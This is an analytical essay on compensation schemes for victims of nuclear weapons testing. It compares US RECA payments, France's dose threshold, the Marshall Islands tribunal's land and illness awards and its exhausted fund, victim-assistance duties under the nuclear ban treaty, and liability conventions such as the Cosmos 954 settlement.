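Suppose a woman lived for five years as an adult in a place where test fallout landed. She received 0.8 mSv in one of those years and almost nothing in the others, and developed stomach cancer at 60. By a rough estimate based on data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, her excess relative risk is 0.0004, so the chance that the tests caused her cancer is about 1 in 2,500. An ordinary civil court would reject her claim at once.

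A woman with stomach cancer who lived in southern Utah from 1953 to 1958 qualifies for compensation under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA). Her cancer is on the list of covered diseases, her five years there exceed the residence requirement, and nobody estimates her dose. If she had lived in Montana and received ten times the dose, she would get nothing.

If she lived on Majuro, the Marshallese capital, in those years, the Tribunal would have had to make her an award, as it would have for a woman from Rongelap with the same cancer. She might never have received all of it, because the money was running out.

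If the woman lived in Tahiti from 1966 to 1971, whether she gets compensation depends on when she applied. Before 2017, CIVEN would have refused her because the estimated probability that radiation caused her illness was 0.04 per cent, below the 1 per cent threshold. If she applied in 2018, before the dose limit became law, she should have won, though perhaps only after the 2021 ruling. If she applied between 2019 and the reform, CIVEN would have refused her because her estimated dose was 0.2 mSv below the 1 mSv limit, a gap well within the uncertainty of the estimate. CIVEN makes exceptions below the limit for people whom science recognises as unusually sensitive, such as women with breast cancer who were exposed as children, but she is not one of them. Under the reformed law she can apply again, and her five years in Tahiti are enough to qualify.

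### The argument over a dose threshold

CIVEN defends the threshold by appealing to the purpose of the Morin law, which is to compensate people whom the tests made ill. Most cancers in Polynesia would have occurred without the tests, so a scheme that cannot refuse claims because the dose was too low will mostly compensate people whose cancers had other causes. CIVEN also argues that 1 mSv is already very favourable to claimants. It is far below the doses at which studies can detect an effect on health, and a fifth of the limit for the public at the time of the tests. Unlike the old 1 per cent test, the threshold does not count smoking or drinking against claimants.

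Critics reply that the 1 mSv threshold was never meant for deciding compensation claims. A report for the Assemblée nationale says it lacks scientific legitimacy ("sans légitimité scientifique"). CIVEN concedes that regulators chose 1 mSv to protect the public and not on medical grounds. The regulators assumed that every dose carries some risk, so the threshold cannot mark the point below which fallout is harmless. CIVEN's statement that there can be no link in the cases it refuses is therefore too strong. For the woman with 0.8 mSv, a link is very unlikely but not impossible.

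The yearly limit is also a poor measure of risk. Somebody who received 0.9 mSv in each of the nine years of atmospheric testing fails the dose test despite a total of 8.1 mSv, while somebody who received 1.1 mSv in a single year passes. CIVEN could easily have defended a limit on the total dose by its own reasoning.

At a dose of exactly 1 mSv, the probability that fallout caused a claimant's illness is about 0.05 per cent, so a scheme that pays everyone at that level pays about 2,000 people for each one whom fallout made ill. The 1 mSv threshold is therefore a very poor way to identify the people whom the tests harmed. Raising it to 20 mSv would identify them better, but France had roughly that rule until 2017 and refused almost everyone, including some whom fallout had made ill.

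A state can also owe compensation for exposing people to a risk, whether or not it caused their cancer. The 2018 commission defended the 1 mSv limit partly on the ground that the state had imposed this radiation on people who had not asked for it. The 2026 text goes further by compensating an illness that embodies a risk of exposure "created by the State". On that view, the woman in Tahiti has a good claim, since the French state exposed her to radiation and she has one of the illnesses that exposure can cause. It is harder to explain why she should receive full compensation for her cancer while an equally exposed neighbour who stayed healthy gets nothing.

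Dropping the threshold is also expensive. France accepted 1,538 claims between 2010 and 2025, by the Sénat's count, and paid out €108 million. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible cost of the reform at €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years. France can vote more money each year if claims come in, but the Marshallese tribunal, which used a similar presumption, had to pay everyone from a fund that could not grow with the number of claims.

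## Valuing the losses and paying the awards

Once a claimant qualifies, somebody has to decide how much to pay and then find the money. Setting the amount is fairly easy for illness, because a law can fix a sum or a doctor can assess the damage. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal also had to value whole atolls that their owners could not use, in a country where people do not normally sell land.

### What the Tribunal awarded Enewetak

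The US Navy moved the people of Enewetak to Ujelang, a smaller and poorer atoll, in December 1947. The American military governor told them they could probably go home in three to five years. They stayed for 33 years and were hungry for much of that time. During those years, the United States exploded 43 nuclear bombs on Enewetak and later used it as a target for long-range missiles. A clean-up in the late 1970s cost at least $100 million but left more than half of the land contaminated.

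In April 2000 the Tribunal awarded the islanders $325 million. It later added $16 million for restoring the soil, which it had left out by mistake, and $45 million in interest. Pevec (2006), who was the islanders' lawyer, explains the claim from their side in *The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal*, and the Congressional Research Service analysed the award for American lawmakers. The table combines their figures.

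| Loss | Period or basis | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Past loss of use | December 1947 to May 1996 | 149 |
| Future loss of use | May 1996 to May 2026 | 50 |
| Interest on loss of use | January 1997 to April 2000 | 45 |
| Restoring the land | Clean-up, soil and plants, less $10 million already paid | 108 |
| Hardship | 33 years on Ujelang | 34 |
| Total | | 386 |

Loss of use is essentially unpaid rent. When the US government takes private property for a limited time, American courts award the owner the rent that free bargaining would have produced. The Tribunal followed that rule, and the appraisers worked out the rent in steps:

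1. They collected several hundred land transactions from the Marshall Islands and fitted a curve to the rents, which rose from about $39 an acre in 1946 to $4,105 in 1996.
2. They multiplied each year's rent by the area out of use. This was all 1,953 acres until the islanders returned in October 1980, and after that the 1,306 acres that were still too contaminated.
3. They subtracted the rental value of Ujelang and the compensation that the United States had already paid.
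4. They added compound interest at the rate on 30-year US government bonds, as if the islanders had saved every dollar of rent.
5. For the 30 years after 1996 they held the rent at $4,105 an acre and discounted it by 8 per cent a year, since money today is worth more than money later.

The Tribunal chose to restore the land by removing soil and spreading potassium, which plants absorb in place of caesium. Contractors would seal the contaminated soil inside a causeway between islands. The islanders also wanted $50 million for houses, power and water, but the Tribunal refused. It reasoned that people normally pay for these out of their income, and that the award for lost rent had already replaced that income.

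The Tribunal admitted that hardship was the most arbitrary part of the award. It allowed each person $4,500 for each of the 16 worst years on Ujelang and $3,000 for each of the other 17, so somebody who endured the whole exile was due $123,000. The islanders had asked for $10,000 a year, based partly on a 1988 US law that compensated Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War.

### The clean-up standard

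The Tribunal required a clean-up that would limit people's radiation dose to 0.15 mSv a year above natural background. A stricter limit raises the award because more soil must be treated and more land counts as unusable, so rent continues to be owed on a larger area. On Enewetak, the clean-up and future rent together came to $158 million, and part of the past rent also depended on this limit.

The Tribunal took its radiation limit from US Environmental Protection Agency guidance for contaminated sites in the United States. To justify applying it in the Marshall Islands, it relied on a 1985 IAEA principle that people across a border should get at least as much protection as people in the country that released the radiation. The Congressional Research Service objected that the IAEA had written this principle mainly for nuclear plants near a border and had since replaced the document. The Marshallese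 had a better argument in a memorandum attached to President Truman's November 1947 order to clear Enewetak. In it, the US government committed to showing that the tests would not expose the islanders to "perceptibly greater danger than, say, the people of the United States".

American practice at home was mixed. The Department of Energy accepted a limit of 0.15 mSv at two former weapons factories, Hanford and Rocky Flats, but nobody will live or farm at either, so it could meet the limit by removing much less soil. Pevec points out, however, that Congress spent more than $400 million cleaning up Kahoolawe, a Hawaiian island with no nuclear contamination.

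The Bush administration's low dose figures for the atolls came from people who live on the cleaner islands and eat a lot of imported food. The Tribunal assumed that a family would eat only local food. On that assumption, the Bikinians' experts calculated that people who resettled Bikini without further clean-up would receive several millisieverts a year, and tens of millisieverts in many places. These doses exceed even the 1 mSv limit the administration preferred. The administration never estimated the cost of a clean-up to 1 mSv, so the extra cost of the Tribunal's stricter standard is unknown.

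The choice of cleanup method also affects the size of an award. In the Nuclear Claims Tribunal's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* on Bikini, the judges compared more than 20 ways of cleaning up the atoll, costing from $218 million to about $1.4 billion. The Bikinians wanted all the contaminated soil replaced, for $504.7 million. The judges chose a cheaper combination that included potassium treatment, for $360.5 million, although it requires treating and monitoring the soil for over a century.

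### Bikini, Utrik and Rongelap

The Bikini award of March 2001 followed the Enewetak method and totalled $563.3 million: $278 million for loss of use, $251.5 million for restoration and $33.8 million for hardship. The judges had already deducted $109 million that the United States had paid towards restoration, along with payments for the use of the land.

The Defender of the Fund, whose job was to argue against claims, hired a separate appraiser. The Bikinians' appraiser valued past loss of use 60 per cent higher than the defender's appraiser did, and future loss nearly three times as high. The judges preferred the higher valuation, partly because the defender's appraiser had relied on doubtful land sales, many by owners deep in debt. The defender also argued that the Bikinians still had the use of their atoll between 1969 and 1978, because some families were living there. The judges disagreed,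 saying that living on contaminated ground does not amount to having the use of it.

The Tribunal made a full award in the case of a boy who had lived on Bikini in the 1970s and died of lymphoma at 11. It concluded that a dose of about 16 mSv had more likely than not caused the disease. The usual risk figures put the odds much lower, which lends some weight to the American complaint that the Tribunal attributed illnesses to radiation too readily.

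The Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded Utrik more than $307 million in late 2006 (RNZ, *Nuclear Claims Tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll*). The largest award, $1.03 billion, went to Rongelap in April 2007 and covered the fall in the value of the land, a clean-up and the islanders' suffering (Johnson 2007, *Pacific Nuclear Victims Awarded One Billion Dollars*). The judges found that the United States had known the atoll was still contaminated when it took the people home in 1957.

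The rent calculation did not suit Rongelap, because its people had lived on their contaminated land for most of the period. According to DMZ Hawaii's *Nuclear War and Its Consequences*, Bill Graham, the Tribunal's Public Advocate, who represented claimants, commissioned research on this problem in 1999. He worried that a method based on Western ideas of property and lost access to dry land would miss what had happened to people who still had access to theirs.

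The four land awards add up to nearly $2.3 billion.

### Were the rents too high?

Loss of use made up $522 million of the $949 million that the Tribunal awarded to Enewetak and Bikini, so American critics concentrated on it. The fullest criticism is the Congressional Research Service's *Loss-of-Use Damages From U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (August 2005), which accepts the basic approach but argues that the rents were about ten times too high.

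Most of the leases in the sample came from Majuro and Kwajalein, the crowded atolls where the shops and offices are. The Marshallese government was the tenant in over 40 per cent of leases. Its cabinet set an official rent of $2,500 an acre in 1979 and $3,000 in 1989, and private landlords copied these rates. Fitting a curve to the rents in the sample gave a rent of $4,105 an acre for remote coral islands in 1996, when Californian farmland rented for about $210. The valuation also included rent for islands that the bombs had vaporised.

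The Congressional Research Service used the country's national accounts to estimate a fair rent of $115 an acre in 1982, rising to $258 in 1990. That comes to $6.4 million for both atolls over those years, compared with the Tribunal's $64 million. By the Tribunal's count, the United States had paid $36 million for the same period, which is more than it owed under the Service's estimate. The same analysis mentions a rent of $112,995 an acre by 2027, but that figure is misleading because it extends the rent curve, whereas the Tribunal held the rent at its 1990s level.

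The criticism of the leases is convincing, because both appraisers had classed Bikini as land for farming and housing, which made commercial rents from the capital a poor guide. Farm rents are not obviously right either. They only reflect what a tenant would pay to grow coconuts, whereas the US government was using Bikini to test hydrogen bombs, and the islanders had never offered to rent out their home.

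But the argument over rent doesn't decide whether the settlement was big enough. Without any award for loss of use, Enewetak and Bikini were still owed $427 million for restoration and hardship. Subtracting the $129 million that the United States had paid for loss of use by 2000 leaves nearly $300 million, while the settlement gave the Tribunal $45.75 million for awards of every kind. A looser clean-up standard would narrow the gap further, but it would have to remove most of the restoration cost to close it.

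The administration also suspected Marshallese politicians of influencing the Tribunal. In 2002 the Marshallese government commissioned Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, to examine the Tribunal. He concluded that its procedures closely resembled American ones and that it was reasonably independent of the country's parliament. The Marshallese government was paying him and had an interest in that conclusion, but the Tribunal's decisions to refuse resettlement costs and choose a cheaper clean-up support it.

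### Prices for an illness

RECA pays fixed sums. From 1990, people downwind of the Nevada tests received $50,000 for a listed cancer, whether it was curable or fatal. Since the 2025 reform, payments have ranged from $25,000 to $100,000, according to the Justice Department (2026). Prices are now about two and a half times what they were in 1990, so even the highest payment buys less than $50,000 did then.

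The Tribunal set a different amount for each illness on its list. By the end of 2004 it had awarded just over $87 million to 1,917 people, an average of about $45,000.

France assesses each claim individually instead of paying fixed sums. The Morin law entitles victims to full reparation, so a doctor examines each claimant and CIVEN values the pain, disability and lost income. By the Sénat's figures, payments up to 2025 averaged about €70,000 for each accepted claim. Individual assessment is fairer to somebody with a long and painful illness, but it is slower. Its precision also seems out of place when the chance that fallout caused the illness may be one in 2,000. A fixed sum suits a scheme with so little evidence about causes, provided that the legislature raises it with inflation.

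### Losses that nobody priced

Some of the worst losses were never given a monetary value. In the Bikini decision, the Nuclear Claims Tribunal accepted that damage to the islanders' culture and social structure might still be going on, but said that quantifying it was "beyond the scope of monetary compensation". Its hardship payments therefore ended in 1980 for Enewetak and 1982 for Bikini. But an anthropologist, Laurence Carucci, told the judges that life after the return to Enewetak was in some ways a more serious form of suffering. Without the plants they had used for canoes, mats and food, people had lost most of the daily work that had made them Enewetak islanders.

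The rent covered only dry land, though the loss of fishing counted towards hardship damages. Bikini has about three square miles of land and a lagoon of 240 square miles, where its people fished and sailed. Ailuk, which the Americans never evacuated, was not among the four atolls that received land awards.

The American and French schemes pay for illness but not for land, livestock or exile. Their lists contain cancers and related diseases, so women cannot claim for repeated miscarriages. They also exclude illness in children born after the tests to exposed parents, whereas the Tribunal made half-awards to the children of exposed mothers. Such claims are hard to value because there is little good evidence that the harm passes to the next generation, but if a scheme requires proof, families go uncompensated while the question remains unsettled.

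### How the Marshallese fund ran out

The plan for the $150 million depended on a return of 12 per cent a year. That was optimistic but not absurd when the two governments signed in June 1983, since long-term US government bonds were paying about 11 per cent. By October 1986, when the agreement took effect, they were paying less than 8 per cent, but nobody had changed the payment schedule. The fund's managers could reach 12 per cent only by taking risks with shares, and they soon lost part of the fund in the crash of 1987.

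By 2001 the fund's earnings had fallen $110 million short of the payments it had to make. The difference had to come out of the original sum, which would have left about $40 million. The fund then lost more in the falling markets of 2001 and 2002 while the payments continued, and by 2005 it held about $4 million.

AFP's *Marshalls nuclear compensation fund runs out of money* (2009) gives a different figure, reporting that the fund had produced more than $300 million in interest. It also reports that $182 million went to the four atolls, about $50 million to health care and about $73 million to people with awards from the Tribunal. These payments add up to about $305 million, roughly the original $150 million plus $160 million of earnings. The $300 million was therefore probably the total the fund paid out, not just the interest.

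Better investments would have helped, but they would not have covered the Tribunal's awards. The four atolls received almost exactly the $183.75 million the agreement had promised them. The Tribunal paid out considerably more than its planned $45.75 million and still owed $23 million to people with listed illnesses. Even if the fund had earned its 12 per cent every year, the Tribunal's share would have covered about half of the illness awards and none of the land awards.

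Because its funds were limited, the Tribunal paid awards in instalments. From 1991 it gave each sick person between 5 and 25 per cent of the award at once, and a further payment each year when there was money. It stopped the annual payments in 2006. At the end of May 2009 the fund held $120,852.87, and in July the Tribunal stopped the first instalments as well. RNZ's *Marshalls Nuclear Claims Tribunal halts compensation payments* (2009) describes this as the first complete halt since 1991.

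The Tribunal had paid almost nothing on land claims by then. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the people of Bikini received $2.3 million of their $563 million award and the people of Enewetak $1.6 million of their $385 million award, about 0.4 per cent in each case. Rongelap and Utrik received nothing from their awards. People with illness awards had received about three-quarters of the total awarded to them. The Tribunal could not pay everyone, and it was surely right to put illness awards ahead of land claims.

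By the end of 2004, more than 40 per cent of the 1,917 people with awards had died before receiving the full amount. By December 2008 it was nearly half of about 2,000, according to AFP's *Marshall Islanders again denied nuclear test payouts* (2008). Most were old or seriously ill when they claimed, so payment by instalments was bound to come too late for some of them. Gregory Danz, the Tribunal's chairman, called the American funding "manifestly inadequate", the phrase the settlement uses in its condition for asking Congress for more. Jack Niedenthal, an official of Bikini's local government, blamed both governments equally for negotiating without working out how large the claims would be.

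### Paying Americans from the budget

RECA could easily have run short too. In 2001, after widening the scheme, Congress set aside $11 million for the year's payments, but the approved claims came to $108 million. Congress then voted whatever sums were necessary to pay everyone for the rest of that year, and soon afterwards guaranteed money for the next ten years, up to a yearly limit. The Marshallese petition reached Congress in the same period, and its claimants are still waiting. Unlike the Marshallese, the people downwind of Nevada had senators, and RECA had no clause saying that a fixed sum settled all claims.

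The difference has grown since Congress revived the scheme in July 2025. By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible claimants, nearly seven times what the United States paid into the Marshallese fund in 1986. It had received over 67,000 claims since the revival and approved over 14,000, with an average award of roughly $70,000. France also pays from its yearly budget, so more successful claims there cost the state more but do not reduce anyone else's payment.

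Compensation paid from the government budget lasts only as long as the law that authorizes it. The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act expired in 2024, and for about a year the Justice Department accepted no new claims. The deadline for claims is now the end of 2027. By then, the youngest people who lived downwind of the atmospheric tests will be about 65. Many cancers appear after that age, and anyone diagnosed after the deadline will have no claim unless Congress extends the law again.

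## United Nations bodies and the nuclear ban treaty

RECA and the Morin law exist because a testing state was willing to pay. When a testing state is unwilling, the cost falls on the government of the people who were exposed. Hundreds of Fijian soldiers and sailors served at the British tests on Kiritimati. In 2015, three years after the UK Supreme Court ruled against the veterans, Fiji's government paid the 24 surviving Fijian veterans about US$5,000 each. Prime Minister Frank Bainimarama said Fiji would not wait for Britain to do the right thing.

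Other countries have tried to make that kind of help a legal duty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states voted for in July 2017, bans nuclear weapons and requires help for people harmed by their use or testing. It took effect in January 2021, and 101 states have now signed or joined it, according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026). Parke heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which lobbied for the treaty.

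### Who owes what under Articles 6 and 7

| Party to the treaty | Its duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Has affected people under its jurisdiction | Provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and see to their social and economic inclusion | 6(1) |
| Has contaminated land | Take "necessary and appropriate measures towards" cleaning it up | 6(2) |
| Is "in a position to do so" | Give affected parties technical, material and financial help, and assist victims | 7(3) and 7(4) |
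| Has used or tested nuclear weapons | Give affected parties "adequate assistance" with their victims and land | 7(6) |

Article 6 of the nuclear ban treaty applies regardless of who set off the bomb. The treaty doesn't define who counts as affected, and it sets no minimum dose, list of illnesses or standard of proof. One government could therefore include the great-grandchildren of exposed people, while another could include only patients with a recognised cancer.

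Only countries that have joined the treaty can claim technical, material and financial help under Article 7, although the separate duty to assist victims does not exclude victims in other countries. The Marshall Islands voted for the treaty in 2017 but did not sign it when it opened for signature that September. When the treaty took effect, Kazakhstan and Kiribati were the only parties with major test sites on their territory.

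No testing state has joined the treaty, so none is bound by the clause that comes closest to making the polluter pay. The United States, Britain and France stayed away from the negotiations and declared on the day of the vote that they never intended to become parties. They objected to the ban, which in their view ignores the reasons they rely on nuclear deterrence. But the treaty allows no reservations, so a testing state cannot accept the duty to victims without also giving up its weapons.

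Article 6 also provides that the affected state's duties do not change the duties of other states "under international law or bilateral agreements". France therefore can't argue that Algeria took over its responsibilities by signing the treaty. The same clause leaves the Section 177 Agreement unchanged, so the treaty does not reopen the American settlement with the Marshall Islands.

### Why the affected state comes first

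The negotiators had practical reasons for giving the first duty to the country that was bombed, even though this seems perverse. Human rights law already makes a government responsible for the health of people under its jurisdiction, and nobody else can run clinics or fence off land there without its consent. This arrangement also lets patients get help without first proving who was at fault. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (Atwood and Delaflora Cassol, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions follow the same pattern. The testing states were never going to join, so a duty on them alone would have helped no one.

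The Marshallese government has objected that this shifts responsibility from the states that tested nuclear weapons to those harmed by the tests. At a UN event in December 2026, a campaigner who had listened to survivors around the world said their common experiences included "the burden placed on the victims" (Karim, 2026, *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum*).

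The action plan the parties adopted in Vienna in 2022 partly supports this objection. Affected states must assess the damage and draw up national plans with budgets and deadlines. Other parties promise to help those with "clearly demonstrated needs". A small country therefore has to document harm from decades ago, often without the testing state's measurements, before anyone owes it money.

The reasons for the rule are good reasons for letting the affected state run the programme, but much weaker reasons for making it pay. The treaty never clearly separates running the programme from paying for it. In *Defining Success at the First Review Conference*, a brief for the think tank BASIC, Brown (2026) urged the parties to settle how they would share the funding.

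### Kazakhstan and Kiribati

Kazakhstan was helping its victims long before the treaty existed. A law of December 1992, passed a year after independence, divides the land around the Semipalatinsk test site into zones by estimated dose over the whole testing period. The worst of the four risk zones covers doses above 1,000 mSv, the next covers 350 to 1,000 mSv, and the lowest starts at 1 mSv. People who lived in a zone during the testing years receive a certificate and a one-off payment that depends on the zone and the length of their stay. Residents can also get extra pay, longer leave and, in the worst zones, earlier retirement. People receive further benefits if an expert council decides that radiation caused their illness or disability.

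Kazakhstan's law pays people for having been exposed, whether or not they fell ill. Neither RECA nor the Morin law does this for people who lived downwind. The approach treats equally exposed neighbours alike, but the payments were small because Kazakhstan has recognised more than a million victims and promised the money while its economy was collapsing. The extra pay and leave go only to people who still live and work in the zones, which rewards them for staying.

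Russia, the Soviet Union's successor, has had a law since 2002 for people who received more than 50 mSv from the Semipalatinsk tests. It is meant for Russian citizens and residents, mostly in the Altai region, and not for Kazakhs across the border. RECA similarly covers people in Utah but not on Rongelap. Kazakhstan depends heavily on Russia and has not brought a claim against it. The United States and Russia helped seal tunnels at Semipalatinsk between 1996 and 2012, at a cost of about $150 million, because they feared theft of the plutonium left inside. Testing states can evidently pay for work abroad when their own security is at stake.

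Kiribati has far fewer resources than Kazakhstan. It has about 130,000 people on scattered atolls, no compensation scheme like Kazakhstan's, and no laboratories like those Kazakhstan took over with its test site. The records of fallout on Kiritimati's villagers are in British and American archives. Both countries tested weapons there, which makes it easier for each to leave the matter to the other. Britain finished clearing its abandoned equipment and waste from the island in 2008, but has not compensated the villagers.

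Article 6 of the treaty puts the same duty on Kiribati as on Kazakhstan, but their needs differ. Surveys have found little radioactivity left on Kiritimati, so Kiribati mainly needs health care and information, whereas Kazakhstan also has to manage a contaminated site of about 18,000 square kilometres. Oemwa Johnson, who describes herself as a fourth-generation survivor, delivered a Kiribati statement to the treaty's parties in March 2025. OHCHR notes that scientists have not yet detected inherited effects of radiation in humans, though they have found them in other species. Kiribati would have to decide for itself whom to count as affected.

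### A mechanism in 2026, but no fund

Kazakhstan and Kiribati have co-chaired the treaty's working group on victims since 2022. Their main proposal was an international trust fund with voluntary contributions from governments. At their first meeting, in Vienna, the treaty's parties agreed only to "discuss the feasibility" of one. At their third meeting, in March 2025, they still disagreed on how it should work, and asked the co-chairs for recommendations "with the aim of establishing, if feasible" a fund at the first review conference. The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban Conference Chaired by Kazakhstan Concludes with Key Agreements* reported this as approval of the fund with a planned launch in 2026, omitting the condition that it be feasible.

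Three months before the review conference, the United Nations held a one-day meeting on victims and clean-up, which the General Assembly had requested in a resolution sponsored by Kazakhstan and Kiribati. All UN members could attend, including the testing states, whether or not they accepted the ban. The meeting could make recommendations but could not provide funding.

Atwood and Delaflora Cassol set out the choices for the fund in June 2026:

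- The UN's disarmament office could run it for about $200,000 a year. The office would have the last word on projects, and the parties could not restrict the fund to themselves.
- The parties could run it themselves, as the members of the Arms Trade Treaty do. They would keep control but need a secretariat, and the Arms Trade Treaty's costs about $620,000 a year.
- They could first collect data on needs and possible donors, then decide on a fund at a later meeting.

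None of these would compensate individuals. The fund would pay for projects such as cancer equipment, training for doctors and radioactive waste management. For the version run by the UN, Atwood and Delaflora Cassol suggest grants of up to $100,000 for a year, or renewable grants of up to $250,000 for up to three years. Grants of that size could help a clinic in Kiribati a good deal, but they could not pay to clean up an atoll. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal put the cost of restoring Enewetak alone at $108 million, more than 400 times the largest grant.

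The review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), governments agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims but postponed the trust fund and did not settle how to pay for longer-term help. Parke gives the decision's title as the "establishment of a voluntary mechanism on international cooperation and assistance". This outcome comes closest to the slowest of the three options.

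The parties had reasons to wait. Nobody has worked out in detail what the victims need or what it would cost, and no donor has guaranteed lasting support. The Marshallese had spent two decades with a body that could award compensation but not pay it, and an empty trust fund would have repeated that experience. But the parties have now spent more than four years discussing whether a fund is feasible. Brown warned in May that further open-ended discussion would suggest that governments can put off the whole obligation indefinitely. Many of the people exposed as children are over 70, and the victims of the 1950s tests will gain little from a fund that starts in the 2030s.

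### The UN human rights office on the Marshall Islands

The treaty covers what other states can do for victims, while OHCHR's 2024 report on the Marshall Islands covers what the testing state still owes them. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, requested the report in an October 2022 resolution. The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, but said in a statement of its position that its total help to the affected communities came to about $850 million.

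OHCHR applied transitional justice, a set of methods developed mainly in countries emerging from dictatorship or civil war. Courts there often cannot deal with all the crimes of the past, so governments combine efforts to establish the truth, hold those responsible to account, repair the damage and prevent a repetition.

Transitional justice suits the Marshall Islands in one respect, since the American courts are closed to claimants and the lump-sum payment did not establish what had happened. It fits badly in another, because it usually follows a change of regime, when new leaders have reason to expose the old ones. The United States has had no such change, and it still holds most of the files. It has declassified over 10 million pages, some of them heavily redacted, but an American study estimates that officials have yet to process another 40 to 80 million. Declassifying further documents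 on the 67 tests would cost between $100 million and $200 million, roughly what the United States paid to settle all the claims in 1986.

OHCHR also found large gaps in how the contamination has been studied and managed. The only nationwide radiological study analysed about 432 of some 1,200 islands in detail. The United States recognises four atolls as affected, but OHCHR rejects that limit because fallout reached others. At Runit Dome on Enewetak, the radioactive waste sits on unlined ground, in contact with groundwater that rises and falls with the tide. The US Department of Energy replies that leaks would hardly matter because the lagoon outside already contains far more radioactivity than the dome. This may well be true, but it also means that people are fishing in a contaminated lagoon.

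OHCHR's most important legal argument is that the Section 177 Agreement does not necessarily rule out further remedies. It points out that the Marshall Islands was under US authority at the time and that the United States controlled the information. OHCHR relies on the International Court of Justice's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, which Britain had detached from Mauritius before independence. The court held that one cannot speak of an international agreement when one party is under the authority of the other. The comparison is good but imperfect, since Britain never put the detachment of Chagos to a vote, whereas the Marshallese voted on their package under UN observation.

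A second argument rests on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that requires its members to provide an effective remedy for violations. This argument is weaker than the first because the United States joined the Covenant only in 1992, 34 years after the last nuclear test in the Marshall Islands, and has long denied that the Covenant applies outside American territory. OHCHR also cites a 2023 General Assembly resolution as reflecting the testing state's responsibility. Such resolutions are not binding, and Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted against this one.

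OHCHR's recommendations are firmer on information than on money. It asks the United States to declassify records with a presumption of disclosure, and to "consider" a formal apology and enough funding for full reparation. It asks the US and Marshallese governments to consider a truth-seeking body and a radiological assessment of the whole of the Marshall Islands. It also asks the Marshallese government to support its National Nuclear Commission, founded in 2017, and to protect the country's records from rising seas and heat. The Marshall Islands has no national archive, and a Swiss foundation has been helping it digitise the Nuclear Claims Tribunal's files.

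OHCHR cannot compel anyone to follow this advice. It consulted the US embassy and the Department of Energy while writing the report, but in February 2025 President Trump ended US participation in the Human Rights Council. That November the United States also did not attend the Council's regular review of the US human rights record. Without US cooperation, a truth-seeking body could still hear Marshallese witnesses, but it would have no access to the unreleased files.

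The General Assembly can, without American consent, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the 1986 settlement is valid. The opinion would not be binding and would award no money. The advisory opinion the Assembly requested on Chagos did not bind Britain either, but in 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty over the islands.

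## Liability agreed before an accident

Several states that tested nuclear weapons denied owing anything for fallout while they were writing rules on who would pay for future reactor accidents, oil spills and falling satellites. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which covers reactor accidents, in 1957, in the middle of the Nevada tests. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability in May 1963, less than three months before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

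Most of these rules impose strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even if no one was careless. The reactor and tanker rules add channelling, which puts all liability for an accident on one named party. Victims then know whom to sue without having to work out, for example, which supplier made a faulty valve. The table shows the main rules. Some liability limits are in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth a little over £1.

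| | Satellites | Reactors in Western Europe | US power reactors | Oil tankers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Launching state | Operator | Operator | Shipowner |
| Proof of fault | Not for damage on the ground | Not needed | Not needed after a severe release | Not needed |
| Limit | None | At least €700 million | About $16.3 billion | Rises with the ship's size to SDR 89.8 million |
| Insurance | None required | Compulsory | $500 million a site, then a levy on all large reactors | Compulsory above 2,000 tonnes of oil |
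| Further money | None | Public funds, to €1.5 billion in all | Whatever Congress votes | Levy on oil importers, to SDR 203 million in all, or 750 million in countries that pay for a third tier |
| Who decides | Diplomats, then a claims commission | Courts of the country with the reactor | Federal court where the accident happened | Courts of the polluted country |
| Time limit | One year, with extensions | 30 years for injury, 10 for other damage | Three years from discovery after a severe release | Three years from the damage, six from the spill |

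### A Soviet satellite in Canada

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) requires a state that launches an object, or lets others launch from its territory, to pay for any damage the object causes on the ground. If two satellites collide in orbit, a state pays only if it was at fault, presumably because both owners chose to operate there.

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, the victim's government has a year to present a claim, but it can revise the amount until a year after the full extent of the damage is known. A similar clause would have helped the Marshall Islands, whose agreement could be reopened only for damage that nobody could have identified in 1986. Other parts of the convention would have helped test victims much less. Individuals cannot claim under it, and a launching state owes nothing to its own nationals, which would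 have excluded victims in Utah and French Polynesia. If the two governments cannot settle, a commission of three decides, but its award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound.

Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The Soviet government had given no warning. Some of the debris was radioactive enough to kill. According to Health Canada's page *COSMOS 954*, the debris fell over 124,000 square kilometres, and a search that lasted until October recovered about 0.1 per cent of the power source.

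The search cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which excluded staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. The claim also left out interest and the cost of American help (Schwartz and Berlin, *After the Fall*, 1982). In the protocol reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the full cost, without expressly accepting liability.

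Under strict liability, Canada did not have to prove Soviet carelessness. It still had to show that it had suffered "damage", which the convention defines as death, injury or harm to property. Nobody was known to be hurt, and most of the claim was for the cost of searching empty land. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made the land unfit for use, which is reasonable but open to dispute. It had also reserved the right to claim for damage discovered later, but gave up that right in the settlement.

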